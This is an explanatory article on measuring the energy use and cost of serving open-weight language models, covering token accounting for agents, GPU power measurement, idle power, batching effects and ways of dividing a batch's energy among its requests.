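# Measuring the Energy and Cost of Running Open-Weight Language Models

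## What do tokens, energy and price each measure?

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish their models' parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. Models published this way are usually called open-weight models.

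Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A developer trains a model once and then serves it continuously, so inference uses most of the electricity. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of a model's life-cycle energy.

People who compare the running costs of models usually count tokens or add up the bill, and less often measure the electricity. These measures can rank models differently because of how models process text.

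### Tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is usually one token, and a long rare word may split into several. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* estimates that 100 tokens of English is about 75 words, or about four characters per token. DeepSeek's *Token & Token Usage* estimates about 0.3 tokens per English character. A page of 4,000 characters is therefore about 1,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule and 1,200 by DeepSeek's. Both rules are rough, but models do split the same text differently, so token counts from two models are not exactly comparable.

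Input tokens are everything that goes into the model: the question, any instructions and documents, and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything the model produces, including thinking tokens, which are the reasoning that many models write out before their answer. Sellers normally bill thinking tokens as output.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A server handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the model processes the input tokens, many at a time. This suits the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, because they perform thousands of calculations in parallel. In decode, the model produces output tokens one after another, since each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

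That dependence works through a mechanism called attention. In every layer of the network, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. It compares the current token with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes the values whose keys match best into its result. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

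The cache saves a great deal of arithmetic, but using it takes energy. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on predicting the performance of model servers, explains that for each new token, the GPU has to fetch the keys and values of all the earlier tokens from its main memory. Doubling the length of the text doubles the amount to fetch. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) compares this with rereading one's notes, which takes less effort than a first reading but still takes some.

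Decode consists largely of moving data, so a single request leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Servers therefore process many requests together. The number they process at once is the batch size, and modern servers let requests join and leave the batch between decode steps. A GPU draws power for as long as a job occupies it, even if the job doesn't keep it busy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) points out that benchmarks running one request at a time therefore give inflated energy figures.

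GPU memory limits how many requests a server can batch together. Each request in the batch has its own KV cache, which grows with every token the model produces. When the memory fills up, the server has to drop a request, discard its cache and recompute that cache later, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) describes.

The size of the model also matters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters each token uses are called active parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to its model card. The arithmetic per token scales with the number of active parameters, but memory has to hold all the parameters.

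### Why agents send the same text again

A chatbot makes one model call to answer one question. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools. It might open a file, change some code, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* that one user request can set off dozens of model calls.

Each of those calls contains the full conversation so far. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), a paper on serving agents, lists the contents as the standing instructions, the task, and everything the model has written and the tools have returned. Kimi K3 also requires its earlier thinking tokens, so tokens it produced once as output become input on each later call.

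Servers avoid most of the repeated work by keeping the KV cache after a call ends. If the next call begins with the same text, the server reuses the stored results and runs prefill only on the text the agent has added. Input tokens that need prefill are called new input, and those whose results come from the cache are called cached input.

Some round numbers make the proportions clearer. In the public coding-agent records that *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* analyses, the median session has 42 calls and grows by about 350 tokens per call. Suppose such a session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and that in each round the model writes 150 tokens and the tools return 200. The last call then has 24,350 tokens of input. But the agent has sent the early part of that text 42 times, and the input over all the calls adds up to 721,350 tokens. If the server keeps everything in its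 cache, including the model's own output, the totals are:

| Type of token | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 18,200 | 2.5% |
| Cached input | 703,150 | 96.6% |
| Output | 6,300 | 0.9% |
| Total | 727,650 | 100% |

The session contains only 24,500 tokens of text if repeated text is counted once, about a thirtieth of the total. The repetition grows faster than the session, so doubling the calls from 42 to 84 would nearly triple total input, to about 2.06 million tokens.

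The input-to-output ratio (input tokens divided by output tokens) is about 114 in this example, but most of the input is old text, and new input is less than three times the output. The high ratio therefore doesn't show that the server spends nearly all its effort on prefill. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) warns against that inference for the same reason, and describes agents as repeated decode over a growing cached context.

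Whether a token is new or cached also depends on how long the server keeps cached text. Kimi's *Model Pricing* page lists a default lifetime of five minutes. If an agent waits ten minutes for a test to finish, the server may have to run prefill on the whole history again, which would add far more new input to the session.

### Three sums for the same task

Let N be the number of new input tokens in a task, C the number of cached input tokens and O the number of output tokens. Each way of accounting for the task is a sum over these types, with a weight for each:

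- Tokens used = N + C + O
- Money charged = (price of new input × N) + (price of cached input × C) + (price of output × O)
- Energy drawn = (joules per new input token × N) + (joules per cached input token × C) + (joules per output token × O)

A plain token count gives every type of token a weight of one. In the example, the total is 727,650, which mostly reflects how often the agent re-sent its history. Two agents could write the same amount and read the same files, but their counts could still differ by a factor of several because one split the work into more calls.

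The weights in the second sum are the seller's list prices, usually given in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is normally much cheaper than new input, and the reduction is called the cache discount. At Kimi's July 2026 list prices for K3 ($3.00 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15.00 for output), the example session would cost about 36 cents. Dividing that by the total number of tokens gives a blended price of about 49 cents per million, which applies only to this mix of new input, cached input and output.

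Some sellers add a fourth category for input tokens written to the cache. Kimi now bills separately for storing K3 input in the cache, and the usage records that Vartziotis and colleagues worked with count these "cache writes" apart from other input. The model has to process these tokens from scratch before the server can store them, so they belong with new input in the energy sum, whatever their price.

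These weights are commercial decisions. A seller can set them to win customers, recover hardware costs or encourage some kinds of use over others. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging inference by the energy it needs, does not treat listed prices as evidence of physical cost, because they do not adjust for quality, speed, caching or subsidies.

The basic unit of energy is the joule, which is one watt of power for one second. A watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 1,000 watt-hours. The average US household used 863 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to US Energy Information Administration data cited by Vartziotis and colleagues. That is about one watt-hour every three seconds.

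The physical weights are harder to write down than prices because they are not constants. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues derive a formula for the GPU energy of a single call from the operations that the chip performs. In simplified notation it is:

Energy = aN + bO(N + C + O/2) + cO

Here *a* is the energy to run prefill on one token, *b* is the energy to read one stored token from the KV cache once, and *c* is the energy for the rest of the work of producing one output token. All three depend on the model and the hardware. The middle term is the important one for agents because it multiplies output by the whole context, since the GPU reads the entire cache for every token the model produces. The O/2 accounts for output tokens joining the cache as the model produces them, so on average half of the output is already there.

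Sorting the terms by token type gives the weights for the third sum. A new input token uses a + bO joules, a cached input token uses bO, and an output token uses c + bO/2. Caching therefore saves exactly *a*, the prefill energy, but not the energy of reading the token. The weight of a cached token also depends on how much the model goes on to write, so it is a hundred times as large in a call with 5,000 output tokens as in a call with 50. Price lists don't vary in this way. Kimi's *API pricing* page, for example, sets uniform rates per token for K3, with no tiers for context length. The energy of an agent's task has to be calculated call by call and then added up, because putting the task's totals into the formula would pair every output token with text from other calls.

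The middle term could be assigned differently. The GPU reads the cache only when it produces output, so one could assign all of the reading energy to output tokens and give cached input a weight of zero without changing the total. A figure for "the energy of a cached token" therefore depends partly on how the energy is assigned, and is meaningful only alongside the weights for the other token types. This is different from omitting the reading altogether, as EcoLogits, an open-source tool for estimating the environmental footprint of AI, does. Vartziotis and colleagues explain that it calculates GPU energy from output tokens alone, so its GPU estimate does not change with context length.

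Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted the formula to models that don't use mixture-of-experts, running on a single GPU, and it has no term for batch size. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how pricing is per token, while hardware consumes energy over a window of time, and some of that energy is fixed however many tokens come out. Any weight per token has to include a share of this fixed energy, and the size of the share depends on how many requests run together.

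A figure for energy per token, meaning joules used divided by tokens processed, needs labels for which tokens it counts and which hardware it covers. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues divide a call's total energy by its output tokens only, which in the example session would give a number about 115 times larger than dividing by all the tokens. A GPU's own energy counter leaves out the rest of the server and the building. The usual correction for cooling and power delivery is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. The research firm SemiAnalysis warns on the *Energy per token* page of its inference benchmark documentation that figures for the chips alone and figures for the whole facility are not interchangeable.

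None of the three sums measures whether the agent succeeded. Energy per task covers every model call made during a task. Energy per solved task is the energy per attempted task divided by the share of tasks solved. An agent that uses 10 Wh per attempt and solves half its tasks therefore uses 20 Wh per solved task.

### Why open weights matter

With a closed model, outsiders can see token counts and prices but not the hardware, batch size or model size. Vartziotis and colleagues, who studied the use of closed models, had to work from low and high guesses at the number of active parameters. With an open-weight model, a researcher can run the same parameters on a known GPU at a known batch size and measure the energy directly. Any company with the hardware can also sell access to an open-weight model, so the model alone doesn't determine the price. Doubleword lists Kimi K3 at $3.00 per million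 input tokens and $15.00 per million output tokens for immediate answers, and at half those prices for work that can wait overnight. The parameters are the same in both cases, so the difference in price must come from how and when the company runs them, or from what it chooses to charge.

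## How is the energy of an open-weight model measured?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own GPU can measure its energy without special equipment. Most NVIDIA GPUs have a power sensor on the board, and software can read it while the model works. The arithmetic is short:

Energy per unit = (E_end − E_start − P_idle × T) / D

E_start and E_end are the GPU's cumulative energy at the beginning and end of a measurement that lasts T seconds. P_idle is the power the GPU draws when idle, which only some researchers subtract. D is the number of output tokens, total tokens, requests or tasks, depending on the researcher's choice. The choices behind these terms can change the result by more than the differences between the models being compared.

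### Reading the GPU

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, offers two kinds of reading. One is a running total. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*, the documentation for the function that returns it, defines the total as the GPU's energy use in millijoules since the driver last reloaded. The other is power in watts, which the researcher has to sample repeatedly and integrate over time. For power readings P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on at times t₀, t₁, t₂, the usual sum is:

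Energy ≈ Σ ½ × (Pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁) × (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

Many studies use Zeus, an open-source library that makes the NVML calls for them.

Vellaisamy and colleagues use the energy counter's running total because their GPUs report power as an average over a full second, which is too coarse for a short burst of decode. However, *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training energy, found the counter on data-centre cards but not on the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own. The study's code uses sampled power when the counter is unavailable and stores the method next to every figure. It also rejects readings of zero, because a counter that fails silently would make any program appear to use no energy.

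Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. For the cards they could physically reach, they also wired an external meter between the power supply and the GPU. They found that a card can read high or low by a fixed percentage, usually within 5%. NVIDIA's documentation had listed an accuracy of within 5 watts, but a 5% error on a card drawing 700 watts is 35 watts.

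They also found a timing error. An A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only 25 milliseconds, so it misses three quarters of the activity. The H100 does the same when the user requests instantaneous power. The standard deviation of the energy error reached 30% on an A100 running a test load that repeated every 100 milliseconds. Adding short pauses between repetitions, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, reduced it to below 5%.

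Longer runs and staggered repetitions reduce the timing error but not the scale error. Comparisons between two settings on the same card are still fairly safe, because both measurements share the same scale error. But if one card reads 5% high and another reads 5% low, they could show a gap of about 10% while using the same energy. *MelT* (2026), a paper on audio processing, found that the energy counter and sampled power agreed to within 1% over long runs. This is a useful check on the software, but it can't rule out a scale error because both readings come from the card's own instruments.

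Researchers disagree about whether to trust energy counters or integrate power readings over time. MUC.DAI, a research centre at Munich's university of applied sciences, reports that the counters often return stale values at intervals below 100 milliseconds and behave differently across platforms. It recommends integrating power unless someone has validated the counter. The choice matters less for long measurements. *Kareus* (2026), a paper on saving energy in training, repeats each piece of work for five seconds because millisecond-scale readings are unreliable.

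The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026) notes that a hotter GPU draws more power for the same computation, so back-to-back trials can bias each other. *Kareus* waits five seconds between trials to bring the GPU below 32°C. This makes trials comparable, but a busy server runs hotter, so a benchmark meant to represent real serving should warm up the GPU first. Vellaisamy and colleagues run ten warm-up rounds before recording.

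### Whether to subtract idle power

*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), a paper on speeding up GPU programs, measured that an idle A100 draws about 77 watts. It multiplied that by the running time and subtracted the result from the total energy, which left the energy the program added. This makes sense for comparing two versions of a program on one card, but less sense for the cost of serving a model, because the operator also pays for the idle energy.

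Including or subtracting idle power can make a large difference to the measured energy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on one H100 GPU with 64 requests at a time. The GPU drew 259 watts and used 0.10 joules per output token, including idle power. Verma measured an idle draw of about 69 watts, so subtracting it would reduce the energy to about 0.073 joules per token.

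The result also depends on which idle state the researcher measures. Boettiger Lab, a Berkeley research group that publishes live energy figures for the open-weight models on its cluster, uses 225 watts for an idle H100 when it estimates what it would take to keep a large model loaded. Subtracting that baseline from Verma's reading would leave only 34 watts, or about 0.013 joules per token. However, the two baselines come from different machines, and Verma doesn't say whether a model was in memory during the idle reading. Vellaisamy and colleagues measure their baseline with the model loaded, the software started and no work on the GPU. They use it to explain their results but don't subtract it from their main figures.

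Boettiger Lab calculates two energy figures. Its "all-in" figure counts all the energy the GPU draws while a model is loaded, including quiet hours. Its "working" figure counts only the energy drawn during minutes when the server handles more than five tokens a second. The all-in figure is closer to the energy the lab pays for, and the working figure is closer to what a benchmark would measure.

### Dividing by tokens, requests or tasks

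Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open-weight model from Meta, with 16 requests at a time and about 4,000 input tokens in each. They then changed only the length of the answers. The first and third rows below are their measurements, and the other two follow from them by division:

| | 10 output tokens each | 512 output tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for all 16 requests | 1,190 J | 5,930 J |
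| Energy per request | 74 J | 371 J |
| Energy per output token | 7.46 J | 0.72 J |
| Energy per token, input and output | 0.018 J | 0.080 J |

The long answers use a tenth as much energy per output token, but five times as much per request and more than four times as much per token overall. Energy per output token falls because the model has to process the 4,000 input tokens either way, and a longer answer spreads that energy over more tokens. Vellaisamy and colleagues therefore describe a run with two numbers, a fixed amount of energy plus an amount for each decode step. By that formula, these two runs give about 1,100 joules of fixed energy and 9.4 joules per step for the whole batch. Readers can use those two numbers to estimate the energy for other answer lengths, at least until the text becomes so long that reading the KV cache noticeably increases the energy per step.

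For agents, the researcher also has to decide whether to count cached input in D. In the 42-call session described earlier, leaving it out would raise energy per token about thirtyfold, although the total energy would be the same.

Averages over time can also mislead. Boettiger Lab divides total energy by total tokens over a whole day or week rather than averaging each minute's ratio. With the per-minute average, a few minutes at five tokens a second could affect the result as much as hours at 3,000.

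Energy per task avoids the question of which tokens to count, but each task needs a clear start and end. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, which store its parameters at lower and higher precision. The study reads the energy counters of the GPU and both CPUs every tenth of a second. It includes idle power and assigns energy to each model call and tool call by its start and end times. This matters for agents because the CPUs keep drawing power while the tests run and the GPU is idle.

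When an attempt runs out of time in this study, the server stops before the final counter reading, so the energy record is incomplete and the main results exclude the attempt. This could make a model that often gets stuck look better than it is, because a stuck agent uses energy without solving anything. The study therefore repeats the analysis with those attempts counted as failures, using the readings from before the deadline, and its findings still hold.

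### How the main benchmarks differ

*Where Do the Joules Go?* uses vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and measures energy with Zeus. The researchers send enough requests to fill the batch and record GPU energy only while it stays full, which excludes the start and end of the run. They divide that energy by the number of output tokens produced in the same period. Requests keep arriving, so the energy includes prefill even though the divisor excludes input tokens. The result describes a busy server and gives little information about one that is half idle.

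Niu, Zhang and colleagues, in *TokenPowerBench*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, collect more kinds of reading. They take GPU power from NVML, processor and memory power from Intel's own counters, and the power of the whole server from its management controller or from a meter in the rack. They label each power sample as prefill or decode, depending on which stage is running, and add up the two groups separately:

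Total energy = prefill energy + decode energy = GPU + processor + memory + other parts

Labeling power readings as prefill or decode works best when all requests in a batch go through the two stages together. On a server that lets requests join at any time, one request may be in prefill while dozens of others are in decode, and a single power reading covers them all. A short prompt may also finish prefill between two sensor updates. The prefill and decode figures are therefore more reliable for long prompts in a controlled test than for live traffic.

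SemiAnalysis publishes two kinds of energy figure in its InferenceX benchmark. The measured figure comes from the chips' own sensors during the run. The "all-in provisioned" figure is the power a facility sets aside for the equipment, including cooling and power delivery, divided by the rate at which the equipment processes tokens. It therefore doesn't change if the chips draw less power than they are allotted. Verma's H100, for example, drew 259 watts, while the card's rating can be as high as 700. The provisioned figure helps a company with a fixed amount of power estimate how many tokens it can sell. The measured figure is better for comparing how much electricity two models use. SemiAnalysis withholds measured energy when the sensor data are invalid or when it is unclear which equipment they cover.

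### From the chip to the building

A GPU's sensor leaves out the processor and memory beside it, the spare machines that stand ready for busy periods, and the cooling. The best evidence on how much these add comes from a closed model, because Google can measure every part of its own service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, studied text prompts in the Gemini app in May 2025. They recorded power at the machines' power supplies, multiplied it by the time each machine spent assigned to a model, multiplied again by the data centre's PUE, and divided by the number of prompts. The median prompt used 0.24 Wh:

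| Part of the system | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while serving | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle spare machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power delivery | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The chips alone account for 0.14 Wh, so the full figure of 0.24 Wh is about 1.7 times as large. The same study also reports 0.10 Wh for a narrower method that counts only active chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, where the machines are busier. Google Cloud's announcement describes this method as counting only active chips, so its result is easy to mistake for the chips' share of the full figure. The often-quoted gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh therefore reflects differences in both how busy the machines are (0.10 against 0.14) and what is counted (0.14 against 0.24).

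Researchers who measure only the GPU's energy can use a multiplier to estimate the total. Elsworth and colleagues give their own multiplier, 1.7, and list two others. MIT Technology Review doubled GPU energy. The AI Energy Score, a public rating of models' energy use, suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and then applying a PUE of 1.2, for a combined multiplier of 1.56.

Google's factor reflects its own chips and an average PUE of 1.09, so a university server room may well need a higher one. None of these multipliers suits a measurement that already has idle power subtracted, because Google's 0.14 Wh includes the chips' baseline draw while they work, and the extra 0.02 Wh covers only periods when machines are idle.

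To get the 0.24 Wh figure, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind the app by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the median prompt, and reported that model's average, so the figure isn't strictly the energy of a typical individual prompt. They also give no token count for it, so it can't be converted to energy per token. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that the study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not Google's other AI products.

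Differences in method matter just as much for open-weight models. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, and found about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (1.7 Wh per prompt) in one and 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt) in the other.

### Dividing a batch's energy among its requests

The power sensor gives one reading for everything on the GPU, so if 64 requests share a card, no instrument on it measures how many joules each one used. An operator who wants to charge customers for energy, or compare two tasks on a shared server, needs a rule for dividing the total among the requests.

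Suppose request A asks a short question about a long document, with 4,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Request B has 100 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Run alone, A uses 200 J and B uses 500 J. Run together, they use 600 J, because they share some of the overhead. Five rules would divide the 600 J like this:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 300 J | 300 J |
| In proportion to all tokens | 492 J | 108 J |
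| In proportion to output tokens | 67 J | 533 J |
| In proportion to energy used alone | 171 J | 429 J |
| Shapley value | 150 J | 450 J |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average energy a request adds to the batch across every order in which the requests could join. In a batch of two requests, A and B, if A adds 200 J when it joins first and 100 J when it joins after B, its share is 150 J.

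A request should not be assigned more energy for sharing a GPU than it would use alone, but each of the first three rules does this to one of the two requests. Both requests benefit only if A's share is between 100 and 200 J. Measurement cannot narrow that range, because the 100 J saving exists only when both requests are present, and no experiment can show which of them produced it. The Shapley value splits the saving equally, while the rule above it gives more of the saving to the request that uses more energy alone.

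A's share of the energy also depends on the other requests in the batch, so the same request could be assigned a different amount an hour later. Assigning each request only the energy it adds to the other would give A 100 J and B 400 J, leaving the last 100 J unassigned.

In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters on real hardware. They ran all 255 non-empty subsets of each group of eight requests on open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which gave them measured Shapley values to compare with simpler rules.

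Dividing energy among requests in proportion to their total tokens assigned roughly a quarter of it to the wrong requests, by the Shapley standard. The error was about 5 to 11% for short chat prompts, but it reached 46% in some tests that mixed short and long prompts. The rule assigns too much energy to long prompts because an input token in prefill uses much less energy than an output token. A shared server that uses this rule would probably assign too much energy to agents for the same reason. Dividing in proportion to the energy each request uses when run alone reduced the error to about 8 to 10%, but a live server can't run every request alone first.

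Luo and colleagues therefore trained a simple formula to predict each request's share from its separate input and output counts. Its error was about 6 to 9%. They haven't yet tested it on live traffic, where requests arrive and finish continuously.

Their reference values also depend on convention, since they subtract idle power before dividing energy among requests, because no particular request causes it. An operator who needs to recover the whole electricity bill would have to divide the idle energy too, perhaps equally or by how long each request stayed on the server. None of this affects the total for a whole workload, so a researcher who controls the machine can avoid the problem by measuring a complete set of similar tasks and reporting the average.

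### What a published figure has to state

A reader who wants to compare two published figures needs to know, for each of them:

- the model, its numerical precision, and the serving software with its version
- the type and number of GPUs
- whether the energy comes from the counter or from sampled power, how often the software took readings, and the driver version
- which equipment the figure covers, and any PUE or other multiplier behind it
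- whether the researchers subtracted idle power, and whether a model was loaded when they measured it
- whether the measurement covers only steady load or a whole run with its quiet periods
- how many requests ran at once, and the average amounts of new input, cached input and output in each
- the divisor, and the rule for splitting energy if requests shared the GPU
- for tasks, how many attempts succeeded and what happened to the ones that ran out of time

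Readers can correct for some omissions. If the researchers report total energy and token counts, readers can recalculate the figure with a different divisor. They can also use a multiplier to roughly adjust a GPU-only figure for the energy it leaves out. A missing batch size is harder to correct for, because energy per token can change many times over with the number of requests the GPU processes at once.

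## Why does energy per token change for the same model?

Energy per token depends on the model, the requests it receives and how the server handles them. Verma measured 0.10 joules per output token for Qwen3-8B on an H100 processing 64 requests together. With one request at a time, the same model on the same GPU used 4.70 joules per token to answer the same test questions.

### Fixed and marginal energy

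Vellaisamy and colleagues split a run's energy into a fixed part, which includes prefill, and a marginal part for each decode step. For a batch of B requests that each produce O output tokens:

- Energy for the whole batch = F + S × O
- Energy per request = (F + S × O) / B
- Energy per output token = F / (B × O) + S / B

F is the fixed energy. S is the energy of one decode step, in which every request in the batch gains one token. Longer answers reduce F / (B × O) but do not change S / B.

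For Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 GPU, with 16 requests of 2,048 input tokens each, the researchers' fit gives about 277 J for F and 5.6 J for S. The formula then gives:

| Output tokens per request | Fixed energy | Decode steps | Whole batch | Per request | Per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 277 J | 56 J | 333 J | 21 J | 2.08 J |
| 128 | 277 J | 719 J | 996 J | 62 J | 0.49 J |
| 512 | 277 J | 2,876 J | 3,153 J | 197 J | 0.38 J |

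Increasing the output from 10 to 512 tokens cuts energy per token by a factor of 5.4 and raises energy per request by a factor of 9.5. A company whose model started writing longer answers could therefore report lower energy per token while using more electricity.

The formula is a straight line fitted to three output lengths, and its energy estimate for the shortest answers can be far off (39% in the worst published case). It also fails for very long answers, because the GPU reads a longer KV cache at every step and so S isn't constant. With 16 requests of 512 input tokens, Llama-3.2-3B used 0.34 J per output token for answers of 128 tokens and 1.60 J for answers of 8,192 tokens.

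The formula from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, given earlier, includes this growth. For a call with N new input tokens and nothing cached, dividing it by the number of output tokens gives:

Energy per output token = aN/O + b(N + O/2) + c

As the answer length O grows, aN/O falls and bO/2 rises, where N is the input length. Energy per output token is lowest when O = √(2aN/b), so an input four times as long doubles the most efficient answer length. Energy per request has no such minimum because every extra token adds to it.

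The measurements behind that formula cover 13 models on H100 GPUs, with inputs and outputs from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Efficiency was generally highest for inputs of 64 tokens and outputs of 128 to 256, and lowest for long inputs with short outputs. The best combination produced about 33 times as many output tokens per joule as the worst. The server settings were the same throughout, so the gap comes only from the input and output lengths.

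### Batch size

Verma's full results cover five versions of four models on the same H100. Energy is in joules per output token:

| Model | 1 request | 16 requests | 64 requests | Reduction from 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 47× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.03 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 44× |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 43× |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed (AWQ) | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.227 | 36× |
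| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 32× |

Verma summarises the reduction as 43 to 47 times, which fits the three uncompressed dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token). *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports a much smaller reduction of 3 to 5 times for larger batches.

Most of the difference probably comes from where each comparison starts. Verma starts at one request, which leaves most of the GPU idle. *Where Do the Joules Go?* looks at servers in production-like use, and the smallest batches in its comparison of number formats have eight requests. In Verma's table, going from 1 to 16 requests cuts energy per token by a factor of 10 to 15, while going from 16 to 64 cuts it by a factor of only about 3. So the two studies roughly agree on how much energy per token a server saves by adding requests once it already has several, though they used different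 tasks and mostly different models.

Batching saves energy partly because requests can share the model's parameters. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, count the data that the GPU has to read for each output token:

Bytes per output token = (size of the parameters) / B + (size of one token's keys and values) × (tokens of history)

The GPU reads the parameters once to produce a token for every request in the batch, so each token's share of the energy for that read falls as the batch grows. But the GPU also has to read each request's own history, which only that request's token uses.

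Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the study, has about 14 GB of parameters at two bytes each. Its keys and values take about 57 kilobytes per token of history. With 10,000 tokens of history in every request, the GPU has to read:

| Batch size | Parameters, per output token | History, per output token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.00 GB | 0.57 GB | 14.57 GB |
| 16 | 0.88 GB | 0.57 GB | 1.45 GB |
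| 64 | 0.22 GB | 0.57 GB | 0.79 GB |
| 256 | 0.05 GB | 0.57 GB | 0.63 GB |

Running 16 requests in a batch instead of one cuts energy per token tenfold, and going from 16 to 64 cuts it by almost half. A batch of 256 would save little more, and its request histories alone would need 147 GB of memory, more than the 144 GB on the researchers' GPU.

Reading less data doesn't cut energy in the same proportion, because the GPU also draws power for as long as the work takes. For Qwen2.5-7B on a GH200, Niu and colleagues fitted this formula, with every quantity measured per output token:

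Joules ≈ 0.012 + 0.119 × (GB of parameters) + 0.180 × (GB of history) + 140 × (seconds)

The formulas use numbers fitted separately for each model and type of GPU. On batch sizes and history lengths left out of the fitting, every average prediction was within 3.73% of the measurement. On the newer GB300 GPU, the largest error for Qwen2.5-7B was 2% with both the data and the time, 35% without the time and 29% without the data. The formulas need the measured running time, so they can explain a run's energy afterwards but can't forecast it without a separate estimate of speed.

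The time term is large for small batches because few tokens share the GPU's idle power. Vellaisamy and colleagues estimated idle energy by multiplying their idle power baseline by the length of each run. Idle energy typically accounted for 79% of the total for single requests with 512 input tokens and 10 output tokens. It accounted for 31% for batches of 16 with 2,048 input tokens and 512 output tokens.

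Batching reduces energy per token less when requests are long. For Llama-3.2-1B with answers of 512 tokens, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that batching 16 requests cut energy per token by a factor of 11.2 with 512 input tokens, but only 3.7 with 4,096. Agents normally have long histories, so figures from short chat prompts probably overstate how much energy batching saves for them.

Prefill stops benefiting from larger batches sooner than decode does, because even a single long input gives the GPU many tokens to process in parallel. With 512 input tokens and one output token on an H100, going from one request to four increased the running time only from 25 to 29 milliseconds and cut energy per request from 6.0 J to 2.3 J. With eight requests, energy per request rose to 4.2 J.

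A larger batch also makes each user wait longer for the next token, so an operator who promises fast replies may have to accept smaller batches and higher energy per token. Memory also limits batch size. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, DeepSeek R1 on eight B200 GPUs was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory, while a smaller coding model's efficiency levelled off at around 512 requests.

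### Long answers and memory

Long answers add tokens, and they also make each token more expensive. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compares two uses of Qwen 3 32B on a single B200 GPU. In one, the model chats without thinking. In the other, it thinks its way through graduate-level science questions:

| | Chat | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
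| Energy per token, 128 requests at once | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J |

A problem-solving response has 11 times as many tokens as a chat response but uses 23 times as much energy, so it uses about 2.1 times as much energy per token. As the table shows, problem solving uses 1.5 times as much energy per token at the same batch size, because each request takes up more memory. Chat can also fit four times as many requests on the GPU, which lowers its energy per token by a further factor of 1.4.

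Long requests quickly fill a GPU's memory. In Verma's figures, with Qwen3-14B loaded on an 80 GB H100, the serving software reported room for 245,088 tokens of KV cache. That is enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens, 29 requests of 8,192 or 7 requests of 32,768. These limits were calculated by division, not measured by adding requests until one failed, and real traffic mixes lengths. But a model that thinks for tens of thousands of tokens can't run in batches as large as one that answers in a paragraph.

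Energy per token can change within a single run. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) let four thinking models write up to 128,000 tokens per answer and recorded the energy used as the answers grew. The last stretch of output used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000 tokens. Because the cache stayed nearly full as the answers grew, the number of requests running together fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting level. GPU power fell much less, to between 78% and 94%, so the server used almost as much electricity to produce far fewer tokens.

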